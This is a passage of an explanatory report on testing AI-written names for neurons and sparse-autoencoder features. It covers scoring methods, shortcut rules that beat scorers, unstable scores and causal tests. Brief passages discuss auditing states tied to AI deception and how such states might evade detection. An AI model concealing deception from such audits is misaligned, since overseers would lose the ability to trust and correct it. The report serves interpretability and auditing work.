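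- *Embedding*: a small model converts the name and each passage into lists of numbers and ranks the passages by similarity to the name. The score is the chance that an activating passage ranks above a non-activating one.

The usual measure for detection and fuzzing is balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ × (share of activating examples with the answer "yes" + share of non-activating examples with the answer "no")

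Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5, regardless of how many examples activate the state. Of the robot's 1,000 labelled frames, 100 activate state 17. The name "person in a doorway" fits 80 of those 100 and doesn't fit 860 of the other 900. With the labels in place of the scorer's answers, balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.80 + 0.96) = 0.88.

A score of 0.88 is too generous for a name that fails to fit a fifth of the state's activations. Half of the score comes from frames that don't activate the state, and nearly all of those are easy to rule out. A name that never fits a non-activating frame gets 0.75 even if it fits only half of the activating ones. Balanced accuracy does rank the names correctly, since "framed figure" would get 0.94, but an engineer who saw only the 0.88 would have little reason to look for a better name.

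The scores differ greatly in price. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each costs about $50 with embeddings, $590 with detection and $680 with fuzzing, using Llama 3.1 70B for the last two. Simulation with the same model costs $3,600 if the model's token probabilities are available, and $18,700 if it has to write out its predictions one token at a time.

### What typical names score

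*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports that the names GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2's neurons had an average simulation score of only 0.15, and that scores fell in deeper layers. But people preferred the names that scored well, according to Bau Lab, so the score measures something about a name's quality.

The passages used for scoring make the score too lenient. A neuron may hardly respond to a small random sample of text, so Bills and colleagues mixed random passages with those that activated it most. Oikarinen and colleagues applied their two tests, which make a concept too narrow or too broad, to this practice. Correlation passed both tests on an ordinary sample but failed on the mixed one, probably because an overly broad name is wrong mostly on moderately unusual text, which is scarce among both the most activating passages and a handful of random ones. *Rigorously Assessing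 Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treated each of GPT-4's names as a claim that the neuron is active on all the texts that fit the name and no others. Even the names GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates.

Autoencoder features do better. Paulo and colleagues report these median scores for an autoencoder with 131,000 features trained on Gemma 2 9B:

| What the scorer judged | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
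|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names by Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Names by a person (100 features) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Random names | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| Names for an autoencoder with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 | – | – |

The names carry information, because random names score no better than guessing. But 0.76 is a modest score, since a name that never fitted the wrong passages could reach it by fitting just over half of the right ones.

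The wrong passages are also easy to recognise. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of text, so a random non-activating passage will seldom contain the word that activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues point out that such passages can't show whether a feature responds to a word everywhere or only in certain contexts. They suggest using passages that activate similar features instead, which would serve as near misses.

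A name can also score high on one measure and low on another. One name, about web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing because the scorer could easily tell a marked web address from other marked text. It scored only 0.19 on simulation because the scorer couldn't tell from the name which part of the address activates the feature. Another name, about words that connect clauses or indicate movement, scored 0.74 on embedding and 0.04 on simulation. Most of the activating passages mentioned movement, but the scorer picked the wrong words in them.

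Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 names described what activated the features in 700 passages. Fuzzing agreed best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60, detection at 0.59 and embedding at 0.32. Embedding scores take little compute, but given this weak agreement they are best used only to discard the worst names. It makes sense to score the remaining names with both detection and fuzzing, because a large gap between the two scores is a warning sign, as it was for the linking-verb feature.

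### A rule that never reads the name

A fuzzing score of 0.84 is not enough to show that a name is good, because a simple rule can score higher without using the name. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested such a rule on 1,001 scoring runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2. The rule, which only counts the marked tokens, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language-model scorers in those runs.

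The rule works because the program that prepares the passages marks tokens differently in the two kinds. In an activating passage, it marks only tokens with at least 30% of the passage's peak activation. To decide how many tokens to mark in each non-activating passage, it counts all the active tokens in each activating passage, including weakly active ones, then averages the counts and rounds up. Non-activating passages therefore have 3.6 marks on average, and activating ones have 1.9. Neuronpedia describes the proportion of marked tokens as the same in both.

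For one feature, every activating passage had one mark and every non-activating passage had two. Anyone who knew this could classify all 25 passages by counting the marks, without reading the text.

The 0.969 somewhat overstates the rule's performance, because Chen supplies the rule with the number of marks in the non-activating passages. A version without this information answers "yes" whenever a passage has fewer marks than the most-marked passage in the run. On 500 new features, this version scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On a small set of runs for Gemma 2 2B, it was unclear whether it scored higher than the language models.

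Other test sets contain different cues. Neuronpedia's activating passages for GPT-2 are 17 tokens long, and the strongest activation is nearly always on the ninth token. Predicting 1 for that token and 0 for the others gives a simulation score of 0.73, far above what real names usually get. The current version of the program by Paulo and colleagues marks the same position in every non-activating passage, and a rule that checks this position reached 0.978.

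Scorers may not use a cue even when the test contains one. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing passages so that both kinds had the same pattern of marks. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but the score from Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001, so that model had evidently not been counting marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have used a different cue. It accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when their middle token was unmarked, though such passages may also be harder to judge.

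The study also did not show that published rankings of features or autoencoders are wrong. For 49 features, Chen compared scores on the stored passages with scores on new passages cut at random positions, using a commercial model called Jev as the scorer. The two sets of scores ranked the features similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.73. This is only weak evidence that the rankings are sound, because when Chen planted a position cue in half of a set of 43 features, the test for damage to the ranking never detected it in 200 attempts.

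The new passages also show that a scorer can use the name. Jev's average simulation score was 0.331 with each feature's own name and 0.013 with another feature's name. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than the usual scorers, scored 0.194 and 0.019. The cues therefore affect how much a high score proves. If a rule can get 0.97 without the name, a language model's 0.84 can't by itself show that the name is good.

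### Getting the passage right but not the word

Simulation scores hide another shortcut, because a correlation over many passages combines two skills. The scorer can predict which passages will activate the state, and it can predict which tokens within them will do so. Chen separates the two:

r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's own average, and r_b is the correlation between the passages' averages. η² is the share of the variation in true activity that lies between passages, and η̂ is defined the same way for the predictions. If the predictions are the same for every token in a passage, the first term is zero and the score can't exceed η.

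Across 400 of the GPT-2 neurons that Bills and colleagues scored, η averaged 0.288 and GPT-4's simulation score averaged 0.160. So a reader who knew only the average activity of each passage, and nothing about individual words, would have scored higher than GPT-4. No real scorer has that information, but the order of the passages in the published files reveals much of it, because the five strongest come first. Predicting 1 for those five and 0 for the rest scores 0.227. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the passages when it made its predictions.

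Predicting the right passages may be all an auditor needs. If a log covers whole conversations, a name that identifies the right conversations is useful even if it is vague about the words. But an auditor who wants to know what the system was processing at a particular moment needs the first term. On Chen's new passages, the first term supplied 0.285 of Jev's 0.331.

### Good scores for an untrained network

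Even a name that passes these checks may belong to a state that reflects nothing the system has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on several versions of the Pythia language models. These included the normal trained model, the model before any training, and two versions in which they had replaced trained weights with random numbers. An explainer named 100 features from each autoencoder, and a scorer tested the names by fuzzing.

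In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest, the random versions scored noticeably lower. In a control, the trained network received new random numbers in place of a token each time that token occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance.

The control suggests that random networks do so well because they still respond to the same word in a similar way each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. One feature from the untrained network responded to "papers", and its name was correct. Other features from random networks got bad names, such as one that responded to "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark" but got a name about people or entities with authority over something.

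To measure how far a feature is tied to single words, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of its activity:

H = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

where qᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i in its strongest examples. H is 0 if a single token accounts for all of the activation, and it grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random ones it stayed low, and the features with higher entropy tended to have worse scores. Only the trained network had features that were active on many different words and still had names that predicted them well.

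These results show that an auditor can't tell from the average score how many of the named features the network had to learn. The name "the word 'papers'" is accurate and its high score is justified, but it would be equally accurate for a network that had learned nothing. As Heap and colleagues point out, the results don't show that autoencoders fail to find learned features.

The random autoencoder in the table above is a different baseline and much easier to beat. Paulo and colleagues kept the trained language model but gave the autoencoder random weights, and the names scored barely above chance. This shows that training the autoencoder matters, but testing whether training the language model matters requires a language model with random weights.

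For a world model that learns from cameras, engineers could run the same comparison with an untrained copy. Some of the copy's states would probably respond to bright frames or vertical edges and so get accurate names. If the trained model's names scored no better, the engineers would have to look at what those names described before concluding that they could read what the model had learned.

### Scores that change with the settings

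Researchers often use average scores to compare autoencoder designs, and an auditor might use individual scores to decide which names to trust. Both uses assume that repeating the test would give similar scores. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, using about 250 features from each of two language models, Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B. They changed one setting at a time: the collection of text, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer, or the wording of the name.

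For each setting, they calculated the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

If every feature keeps the same score when the setting changes, the ICC is 1. Values below 0.5 usually count as poor, and a value around 0 means that a feature's score in one run says nothing about its score in the next. The first figure in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus:

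| Setting changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the name | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Together, these settings affected the scores more than the type of autoencoder did, for every score and both models. In the simulation scores for Pythia, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. The type of autoencoder had its largest share, 11%, in the detection scores for Apertus, where the collection of text accounted for 50%. If two papers use different text, a small difference between their autoencoders' scores is therefore weak evidence of which design is better.

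Averages over many features were much steadier than individual scores. Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four collections of text. But for most of the scores, a feature in the top ten for one draw of examples was about as likely as a random feature to be in the top ten for another. This is a bigger problem for auditors than for people who design autoencoders, because auditors rely on particular names. Auditors also can't spot the problem by comparing names from different runs, because the names stayed similar even when their scores changed a lot.

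Some of this instability is less serious than it looks. A feature for computer code may deserve different scores on Wikipedia and on GitHub, though that can't explain why scores also changed between two collections of general web text. The ICC can also be low because the features were all about equally easy to name, which leaves little variance between them. Small samples are noisy, so using more examples should reduce the variation caused by which examples are drawn, even if other problems remain. The study used a single scorer and one layer of each model, so its exact percentages may not hold for other scorers or layers.

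The results for fuzzing are harder to reconcile with earlier work. Paulo and colleagues found that it agreed best with people's ratings, while van der Ben and colleagues found it unreliable under every change, even when only the wording of the name changed. Both findings could be right, since a score can agree with people's ratings across a varied set of names and still be too noisy to separate similar ones. Fuzzing also has the problem of cues in its marks. Detection is probably the better default, with fuzzing as an extra check on whether the name picks out the right words.

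### How to report a score

A score is easier to interpret beside two others from the same examples. One comes from the best rule that ignores the name, such as counting marks or checking a fixed position. The other comes from a shuffled name, meaning the name of a different state. Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about a name only if

score with the real name > score of the best rule, and
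score with a shuffled name ≤ score of the best rule.

For state 17, the rule might read the time on each frame. Suppose 96 of the 100 activating frames come from office hours, while the engineers took the other 900 from the whole day and only 360 of those fall in office hours. The engineers also try the names of 20 other states (all figures are invented):

| What predicts state 17 | Balanced accuracy |
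|---|---|
| "Framed figure" | 0.94 |
| "Person in a doorway" | 0.88 |
| "The frame is from office hours" | 0.78 |
| Names of 20 other states, average | 0.51 |

"Person in a doorway" passes, but it beats a clock by only 0.10. The engineers can remove most of the clock's advantage by choosing non-activating frames from office hours too. The name's score would then fall slightly, from 0.88 to 0.84 if all 40 non-activating frames that show a person in a doorway are from office hours, because they would make up 40 of 360 frames instead of 40 of 900.

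In text, the equivalent precautions are to cut passages at random positions and to give both kinds of passage the same pattern of marks. For simulation, Chen also recommends reporting the part of the score that comes from within passages. The best rule depends on the system, so finding it requires thinking about how the examples were chosen. For a robot, the rule might use the time, the room or the camera instead of a word's position.

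The engineers should score each name on examples that the explainer hasn't seen, drawn from the full range of activation strengths. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating examples, ten from each decile, and 100 non-activating ones. Some of the non-activating examples should be near misses, scored separately, because mixing them into a large random set would hide most of the mistakes.

Researchers should then repeat the test with a new draw of examples. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest treating scores with caution if the intraclass correlation (ICC) is below 0.5, or if the best-scoring features in one run are less than twice as likely as random features to be among the best in another. They also ask researchers to report the text, the method of choosing examples, the number of draws and the version of the explainer. For a whole set of names, the report should include scores from a copy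 of the system with random weights.

The log entry for state 17 could read: "Person in a doorway. Balanced accuracy 0.84 in office hours; time of day 0.50; shuffled names 0.51; range over five draws 0.79–0.88. Fits 80 of 100 activating frames." The last figure is the name's precision, which an auditor can't calculate from the balanced accuracy.

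## Testing a name on new inputs and by changing the state

The scores in state 17's log entry all come from frames that one office camera recorded in March. If the robot moves to a warehouse, the engineers can't tell from those scores whether the name still fits.

A name can get a good score despite a large error, even when the data stay the same. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* illustrates this with a neuron that is named "the years 2000 and 2001" but is active only on "2000". Suppose the test uses the five passages that activate the neuron most and five random ones. The error can only show up if one of the random passages contains "2001". If 0.1% of all passages contain it, the chance of this is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the test would miss the error 199 times out of 200.

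To measure how often this happens, the paper also tested 300 of GPT-4's names for GPT-2 neurons on new sentences. All 300 had simulation scores of at least 0.8. Only 64% of the sentences that fitted a name activated its neuron, and the names fitted only 50% of the sentences that activated their neurons. Among these 300, names with higher simulation scores did no better on the new sentences. So it is worth testing a name on inputs that a random sample of the original recordings would rarely contain.

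### One neuron in four collections of text

The simplest such test is to check the name on a different collection of data. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers ran it on four collections of sentences and looked at the ten sentences in each that most activated each neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and reported an event, and those from online novels described somebody taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would probably have been confident in a name that didn't fit the others.

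Two people judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top ten or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons but in only 14% of the random sets, so the patterns were not just imagined. But a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections. Arbitrary directions in the activation space also produced patterns about as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern is not good evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit.

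Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this largely to how the model arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the activation space. The sentences that lie furthest in any direction are often close neighbours, so they share a topic whatever the direction represents. In another collection, a different group of neighbours lies furthest in the same direction.

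For 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or steadily less frequent in all four collections as the neuron's activation rose. This would almost never happen by chance.

The study examined only 25 neurons of an old model and used one activation for each whole sentence, so autoencoder features may well do better. Even so, it takes little work to write the name from one collection and score it on another with different subjects and a different style. For state 17, the second collection could come from the warehouse. If the frames there that activate the state most strongly show pallets between shelf posts, the engineers should keep "framed" and reconsider "figure".

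### The same sentence in two alphabets

A new collection changes the topic, style and vocabulary at once, so it is hard to tell which change made a name fail. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) changed the form of a sentence and kept its meaning. The test used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. People write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so the two versions have the same words.

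Karne looked for features of Gemma 3 27B that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation of it. Such features probably respond to something in the meaning, since the two sentences share neither words nor alphabet. A language model then discarded features whose names described the form of the text instead of its content. If the remaining names are right, the features should also be active on other versions of the same sentence. The miss rate is the share of cases in which they were inactive:

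| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Russian, original translation | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, features missed the meaning about four times as often in Serbian (averaged over both alphabets) as in reworded English. A feature named "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier when it was written in English, Russian or Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. A feature for "diseases and conditions" failed on a sentence about infectious diseases only in Latin-script Serbian.

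The fourfold gap is probably an overestimate, because Karne chose features that were already active in English and Russian. This can't explain the difference between the two Serbian alphabets, since neither was used to choose the features. The most likely explanation is how much text the model saw in each language and alphabet during training. About 40–45% of web pages are in English, 6–7% in Russian and less than 0.3% in Serbian, and most Serbian text online uses the Latin alphabet. But nobody has tested this explanation directly.

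A miss also doesn't prove that the model failed to understand the sentence. Karne points out that a broader feature may have become active instead. The test checks only the last token, so a feature that was active only earlier in the sentence counts as a miss. For an auditor who watches one feature, though, it makes little difference whether the model failed to represent the concept or represented it with another feature.

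The names gave no sign of these failures. In a sample of the features that Karne checked, the names mostly fitted the features' strongest examples, and a second explainer's names had the same problem. A log entry for a language model should therefore list the languages in which somebody has tested the name. The equivalent test for the robot would be to show it the same scene at night, from a different height, or with the person in a wheelchair.

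### Trying to break the name

Translations and rewordings are still ordinary text. A tougher approach is to guess how a name might be wrong and build inputs that would expose the mistake. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, did this for features that seem to represent reasoning. Researchers usually find such features by comparing text in which a model reasons step by step with other text. The measure is often Cohen's d:

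d = (average activation on reasoning text − average activation on other text) / typical spread within each kind of text

Ma and colleagues took the 100 features with the highest d in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning text. For each feature, they inserted a few of the tokens that activated it most into ordinary web text. A feature that tracks reasoning shouldn't respond to the insertions, because inserting "wait" into a news story three times adds no reasoning.

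Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active. These figures include small effects (d as low as 0.2) and are based on whichever way of inserting the tokens worked best. In the 14 combinations covered in the main part of the paper, 23% to 66% of features showed a large effect (d of at least 0.8), which is a more cautious estimate of how many "reasoning" features are mainly word detectors.

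Ma and colleagues tested 248 of the features that had not responded. Gemini 3 Pro used the examples that activated each feature most strongly to propose a pattern the feature might respond to, then wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first kind was text that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and it counted if the feature's activation exceeded half its peak. The second was reasoning text reworded without changing the argument, and it counted if activation stayed below 5% of the peak. The model had up to ten rounds to produce three valid counterexamples of each kind.

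None of the 248 features passed. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", whether or not any reasoning followed. This is strong evidence against taking the name "reasoning" literally, but weaker evidence that the features are unrelated to reasoning, because such a persistent search might find a few exceptions to almost any name. Running the same search on features whose names nobody disputes would give a useful comparison. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could represent reasoning across many features, with no single feature that tracks it.

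They also suggest why autoencoders might prefer the stock phrases. Suppose reasoning text always adds a fixed cue to the activations, such as the direction for "wait", plus a varied part that differs from one argument to the next. The autoencoder looks for feature strengths z₁, z₂, … that minimise

(squared error of the rebuilt activations) + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

If the features are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, the penalty shrinks each strength by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. Suppose the cue has strength 1, and the varied part has the same overall strength spread over 100 directions, typically 0.1 in each. With λ = 0.4, the penalty reduces the cue's strength to 0.8 and sets about 95 of the other 100 strengths to zero, so the autoencoder keeps the word but loses most of the reasoning.

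This is a simplified model and does not describe how real autoencoders train. But if it is roughly right, the problem should affect any concept that takes many forms and comes with a few stock phrases, and deception seems a likely case.

Counterexamples can also be part of routine naming. The agents described earlier mostly wrote inputs that fit a name, so they could miss that it was too narrow. The agent in Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, also writes near misses, which should leave the feature inactive. The score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates:

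score = 2 × A × B / (A + B)

Here A is the share of fitting inputs that activate the feature and B is the share of near misses that don't. If A is 0.9 and B is 0.5, the score is 0.64, so a name must pass both halves of the test to score well. On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, this agent's names scored 0.91, compared with 0.78 for names from SAGE, the agent by Han and colleagues. The comparison somewhat favours the newer agent because it uses this same score to revise its names.

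### Swapping, removing and amplifying states

A name could pass all of these tests even if the system never used the state for anything. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) reports that, in small models trained on artificial languages, most features had no causal effect on the computation. To find out whether a system uses a state in the way its name suggests, somebody has to change the state and watch what happens.

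One method is to swap in a value from another input. Suppose a neuron is named "years", and the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The experimenter runs the model on "The year after 2000 is", records the neuron's activation, and puts that value into the run about 2023. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now output 2001. If it still outputs 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year, at least for this task.

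*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applied this test to GPT-2 with tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. For each concept, it swapped groups of neurons, starting with those whose names GPT-4 rated most likely to match the concept. On most tasks, this changed the answers about as often as swapping randomly chosen neurons. Swapping neurons with names about numbers changed the answers more often than swapping random ones.

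The names were a poor guide to which neurons mattered. Groups of the same size had much larger effects when the researchers chose neurons whose measured activity followed the concept in the test inputs. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. So the names did not fail the test simply because the model spread each concept over too many neurons for a modest group to matter. No single neuron changed the model's behaviour on any task, so an auditor who tests one state at a time could wrongly conclude that it does nothing.

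Another method is to set a state to zero. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used a feature's weights to predict which word it promotes, then set the feature to zero in a run where it was active. They compared the change in that word's score with the effect of zeroing another feature that was equally active at the same point but had no clear set of associated words. The predicted feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. This supports a specific claim about what the feature does, because the researchers predicted the word before the test.

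Amplifying a state is easier, but the results are harder to interpret. When Ma and colleagues amplified three of their "reasoning" features in Gemma 3 12B, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. The features clearly affected the model, but the strong amplification may simply have disrupted it. An improvement would have been ambiguous too, since a feature for "wait" could lengthen a model's reasoning just by making it write "wait" more often.

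Paulo and colleagues turned amplification into a score for names. They cut passages off at the first token that activates a feature, and let the model continue each passage twice, once normally and once with the feature amplified. A second model then reads each continuation, followed by the statement that it contains an amplified amount of something, and calculates how probable the name is as the next words. The *intervention score* is

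S = average of log p(name | amplified text) − average of log p(name | normal text)

If amplification raises the probability of the name "numbers" from 0.1% to 0.4%, the name's score rises by log 4, or about 1.4. A name that describes the original passage but not the feature's effect gains almost nothing, because it is about equally probable after both continuations.

A large enough change to the model's state could make almost any feature score well, for instance by forcing the model to repeat one word. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjust the size of the change for each feature until it shifts the model's predictions by a fixed amount. With this control, features from a trained autoencoder scored higher than those from a random one, and real names scored higher than shuffled ones. Scores were low in early layers and higher near the output. The early scores may be low partly because the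 model wrote at most eight new tokens, which gave slow or indirect effects little time to appear.

Features with high fuzzing scores tended to have slightly lower intervention scores, so an auditor can't substitute one score for the other. The two scores also applied to separately written names, one based on what activates the feature and the other on its effects, and both names may well be right.

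### What activates a state and what the state does

An autoencoder uses one set of weights to determine when a feature is active and another to determine what the feature adds to the network's activations. In the formulas given earlier, f = max(0, Wx + b) and x̂ = Vf + c, these are the feature's row in W and its column in V. Training doesn't require the two to represent the same concept. One reason they might differ in a language model is that the model has to predict the next word. After "primary", promoting "school" is more useful than promoting "primary" again.

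*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes such a feature in Gemma 2. It is active on the word "primary", and its direction in the activation space matches that word. But moderately amplifying the feature didn't make the model write about anything primary, and strongly amplifying it made the model repeat "school". Another feature's direction matched the word "hair", though "hair" was not among the words that activated the feature most. Moderately amplifying this feature produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

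Arad and colleagues gave every feature two scores to see how common each type is. The input score measures how far the words that activate a feature overlap with the words its direction matches. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature promotes those matching words. Few features scored high on both. Input scores were high in the first half of the network, output scores were high in the last third, and both were low in between. Activating examples alone are therefore not enough for choosing a feature to change a model's behaviour. Discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective.

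Liu and colleagues wrote separate names for the two roles. They took 215 features for which both names had passed their tests, and sorted them by how the names were related:

| Relation between the names | Share of features | What activates the feature | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
| Different but connected | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai" |
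| No established connection | 7.0% | "progress" and related forms | British usage such as "whilst" |

A language model helped to sort the pairs, and the line between the same concept and a connected one is partly subjective. Someone else might say that construction materials and mortar are as far apart as tourism and Malibu. The unconnected pairs are more worrying for an auditor, who would never guess from "progress" that the feature promotes British English. Some connected pairs could also mislead. Neuronpedia's name for one feature is about isolation and individualism, and the feature is active on "alone", but it promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel".

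Many features may have no short name that describes what they do. By Liu and Deng's measure, only about a quarter of Gemma 2's features promote a coherent set of words, though the share depends on their cut-offs, which they set at the median of one layer. They suggest that other features may direct the model's attention, either by changing what it attends to elsewhere in the text or by making the feature's own position more likely to attract attention later. An auditor who reads only the promoted words might dismiss such a feature as noise, even though removing it could change which part of a document the model uses.

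The name an auditor needs depends on the question. To find out what the system was responding to at a given moment, the auditor needs a name for what activates the state. If a log shows that state 17 was active in the lobby at six in the morning, an auditor who knows the state as "framed figure" can look for a poster. The name "makes the robot slow down" wouldn't explain why the state was active. To predict what the system will do next, or what would happen if engineers switched the state off, the auditor needs a name for the state's effects. "Framed figure" is not enough for this, because the auditor can't tell from it whether the robot brakes for posters as well as for people.

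Most logs record only that a state was active, so the first name to write is the one for what activates the state. But a safety audit is about what the system will do, and an auditor shouldn't infer that from the first name alone. If a safety decision depends on a state, the log should include both this name and one for the state's effects, each with its own test results, or a note that nobody has tested the effects.

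In a plan made by a brain-like AGI, a name that describes a node's effects would probably matter more than one that describes its usual inputs. A node in such a plan is active because the system is considering an action, and the camera frames that usually activate it may have little to do with that action. To judge whether the plan is dangerous, an auditor has to know what the world model predicts will follow.

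## Naming millions of states and keeping the names current

People can manage to write and test two names for every state of a delivery robot with a few hundred states, one for what activates the state and one for its effects. But the world model that Byrnes imagines has ten million states. At one minute per state, the work would take one person about 167,000 hours, or 83 years at 2,000 working hours a year. This estimate is low, because experts need nearly a minute just to judge an existing name.

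### What ten million names cost

Language models are far cheaper. In July 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that naming 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while earlier methods would cost about $200,000. At the rates for those two models, naming ten million states would cost about $9,000 to $57,000.

The price of having a small model write a name in a single attempt has hardly changed since then. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports $0.0002 per name with GPT-4o mini. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) reports about the same price, and $0.003 per name with the larger GPT-4o.

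More thorough methods cost more. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built an agent that tests and revises its names up to four times. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, had GPT-5.2 name each feature from 40 examples. GPT-5 mini then checked the name by writing texts that should and shouldn't activate the feature and judging 250 Wikipedia sentences.

| Method | Cost per state | Cost for ten million |
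|---|---|---|
| One attempt by GPT-4o mini | $0.0002 | $2,000 |
| One attempt by GPT-4o | $0.003 | $30,000 |
| Up to four revisions by GPT-4o mini | $0.0061 | $61,000 |
| One attempt by GPT-5.2, checks by GPT-5 mini | $0.0235 | $235,000 |
| Up to four revisions by GPT-5.4 (projected) | $0.124 | $1.24 million |

The last figure may be too low, because the same projection gives less than a third of the measured cost for GPT-4o mini.

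It is also unclear whether the revisions improve the names. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a revised name ranked first for 79% of features. But each feature had four revised names and one original, so a revised name would rank first about 80% of the time if all five were equally good. With GPT-4o mini, the figure was only 64%, so the original ranked first more often than the 20% expected if the names were equally good. The agent does have other advantages. It reports when two different names fit a feature about equally well, and it keeps a record of every test.

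Checking a name takes more work than writing it, even when a machine does both. In the procedure used by Chen and colleagues, checking uses 86% of the tokens. At EleutherAI's 2024 prices, naming a million features with GPT-4o mini would have cost $160, while judging 100 passages for each feature would have cost about $2,500.

A company that trains advanced AI could easily afford any of these sums. However, a wrong name can get a high automatic score, so people still have to check some names, and they can check only a tiny share of ten million.

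### What a sample can certify

Suppose people check 300 randomly chosen names and find no errors. If 1% of all the names were wrong, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The sample therefore rules out error rates above about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. A set of ten million names could still contain 100,000 wrong ones.

In general, *n* random names without an error rule out error rates above roughly 3/*n*:

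| Names checked, no errors found | Highest error rate still possible | Wrong names among ten million | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 500 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 | 5,000 hours |

These limits assume that the people checking notice every wrong name. If they notice only half, the error rate could be as high as about 2% after they check 300 names and find no errors.

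A sample with no errors is also unlikely, given how often machine-written names fail. If 30 of the 300 names are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 7% and 14%, or 700,000 to 1.4 million wrong names. This estimate is accurate enough to decide whether to use the names at all, but it doesn't identify the wrong ones.

People also can't learn much from an overall error rate about the few states that matter most. If 500 of the ten million states relate to deception, a random sample of 300 has only a 1.5% chance of including one. It would be better to check all 500, which takes about a working day at a minute each. Choosing them by name alone would miss any deception state with the wrong name, so people could also include states that respond to labelled examples of deception, or that make the system deceive when somebody amplifies them.

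### Three experts and 16,384 features

Kim and colleagues tried to cover a whole autoencoder with a few hours of expert work. Their program, DECODE, selects features for a person to judge and extends those judgements to the rest. Their three researchers used it to sort the 16,384 Gemma features mentioned earlier.

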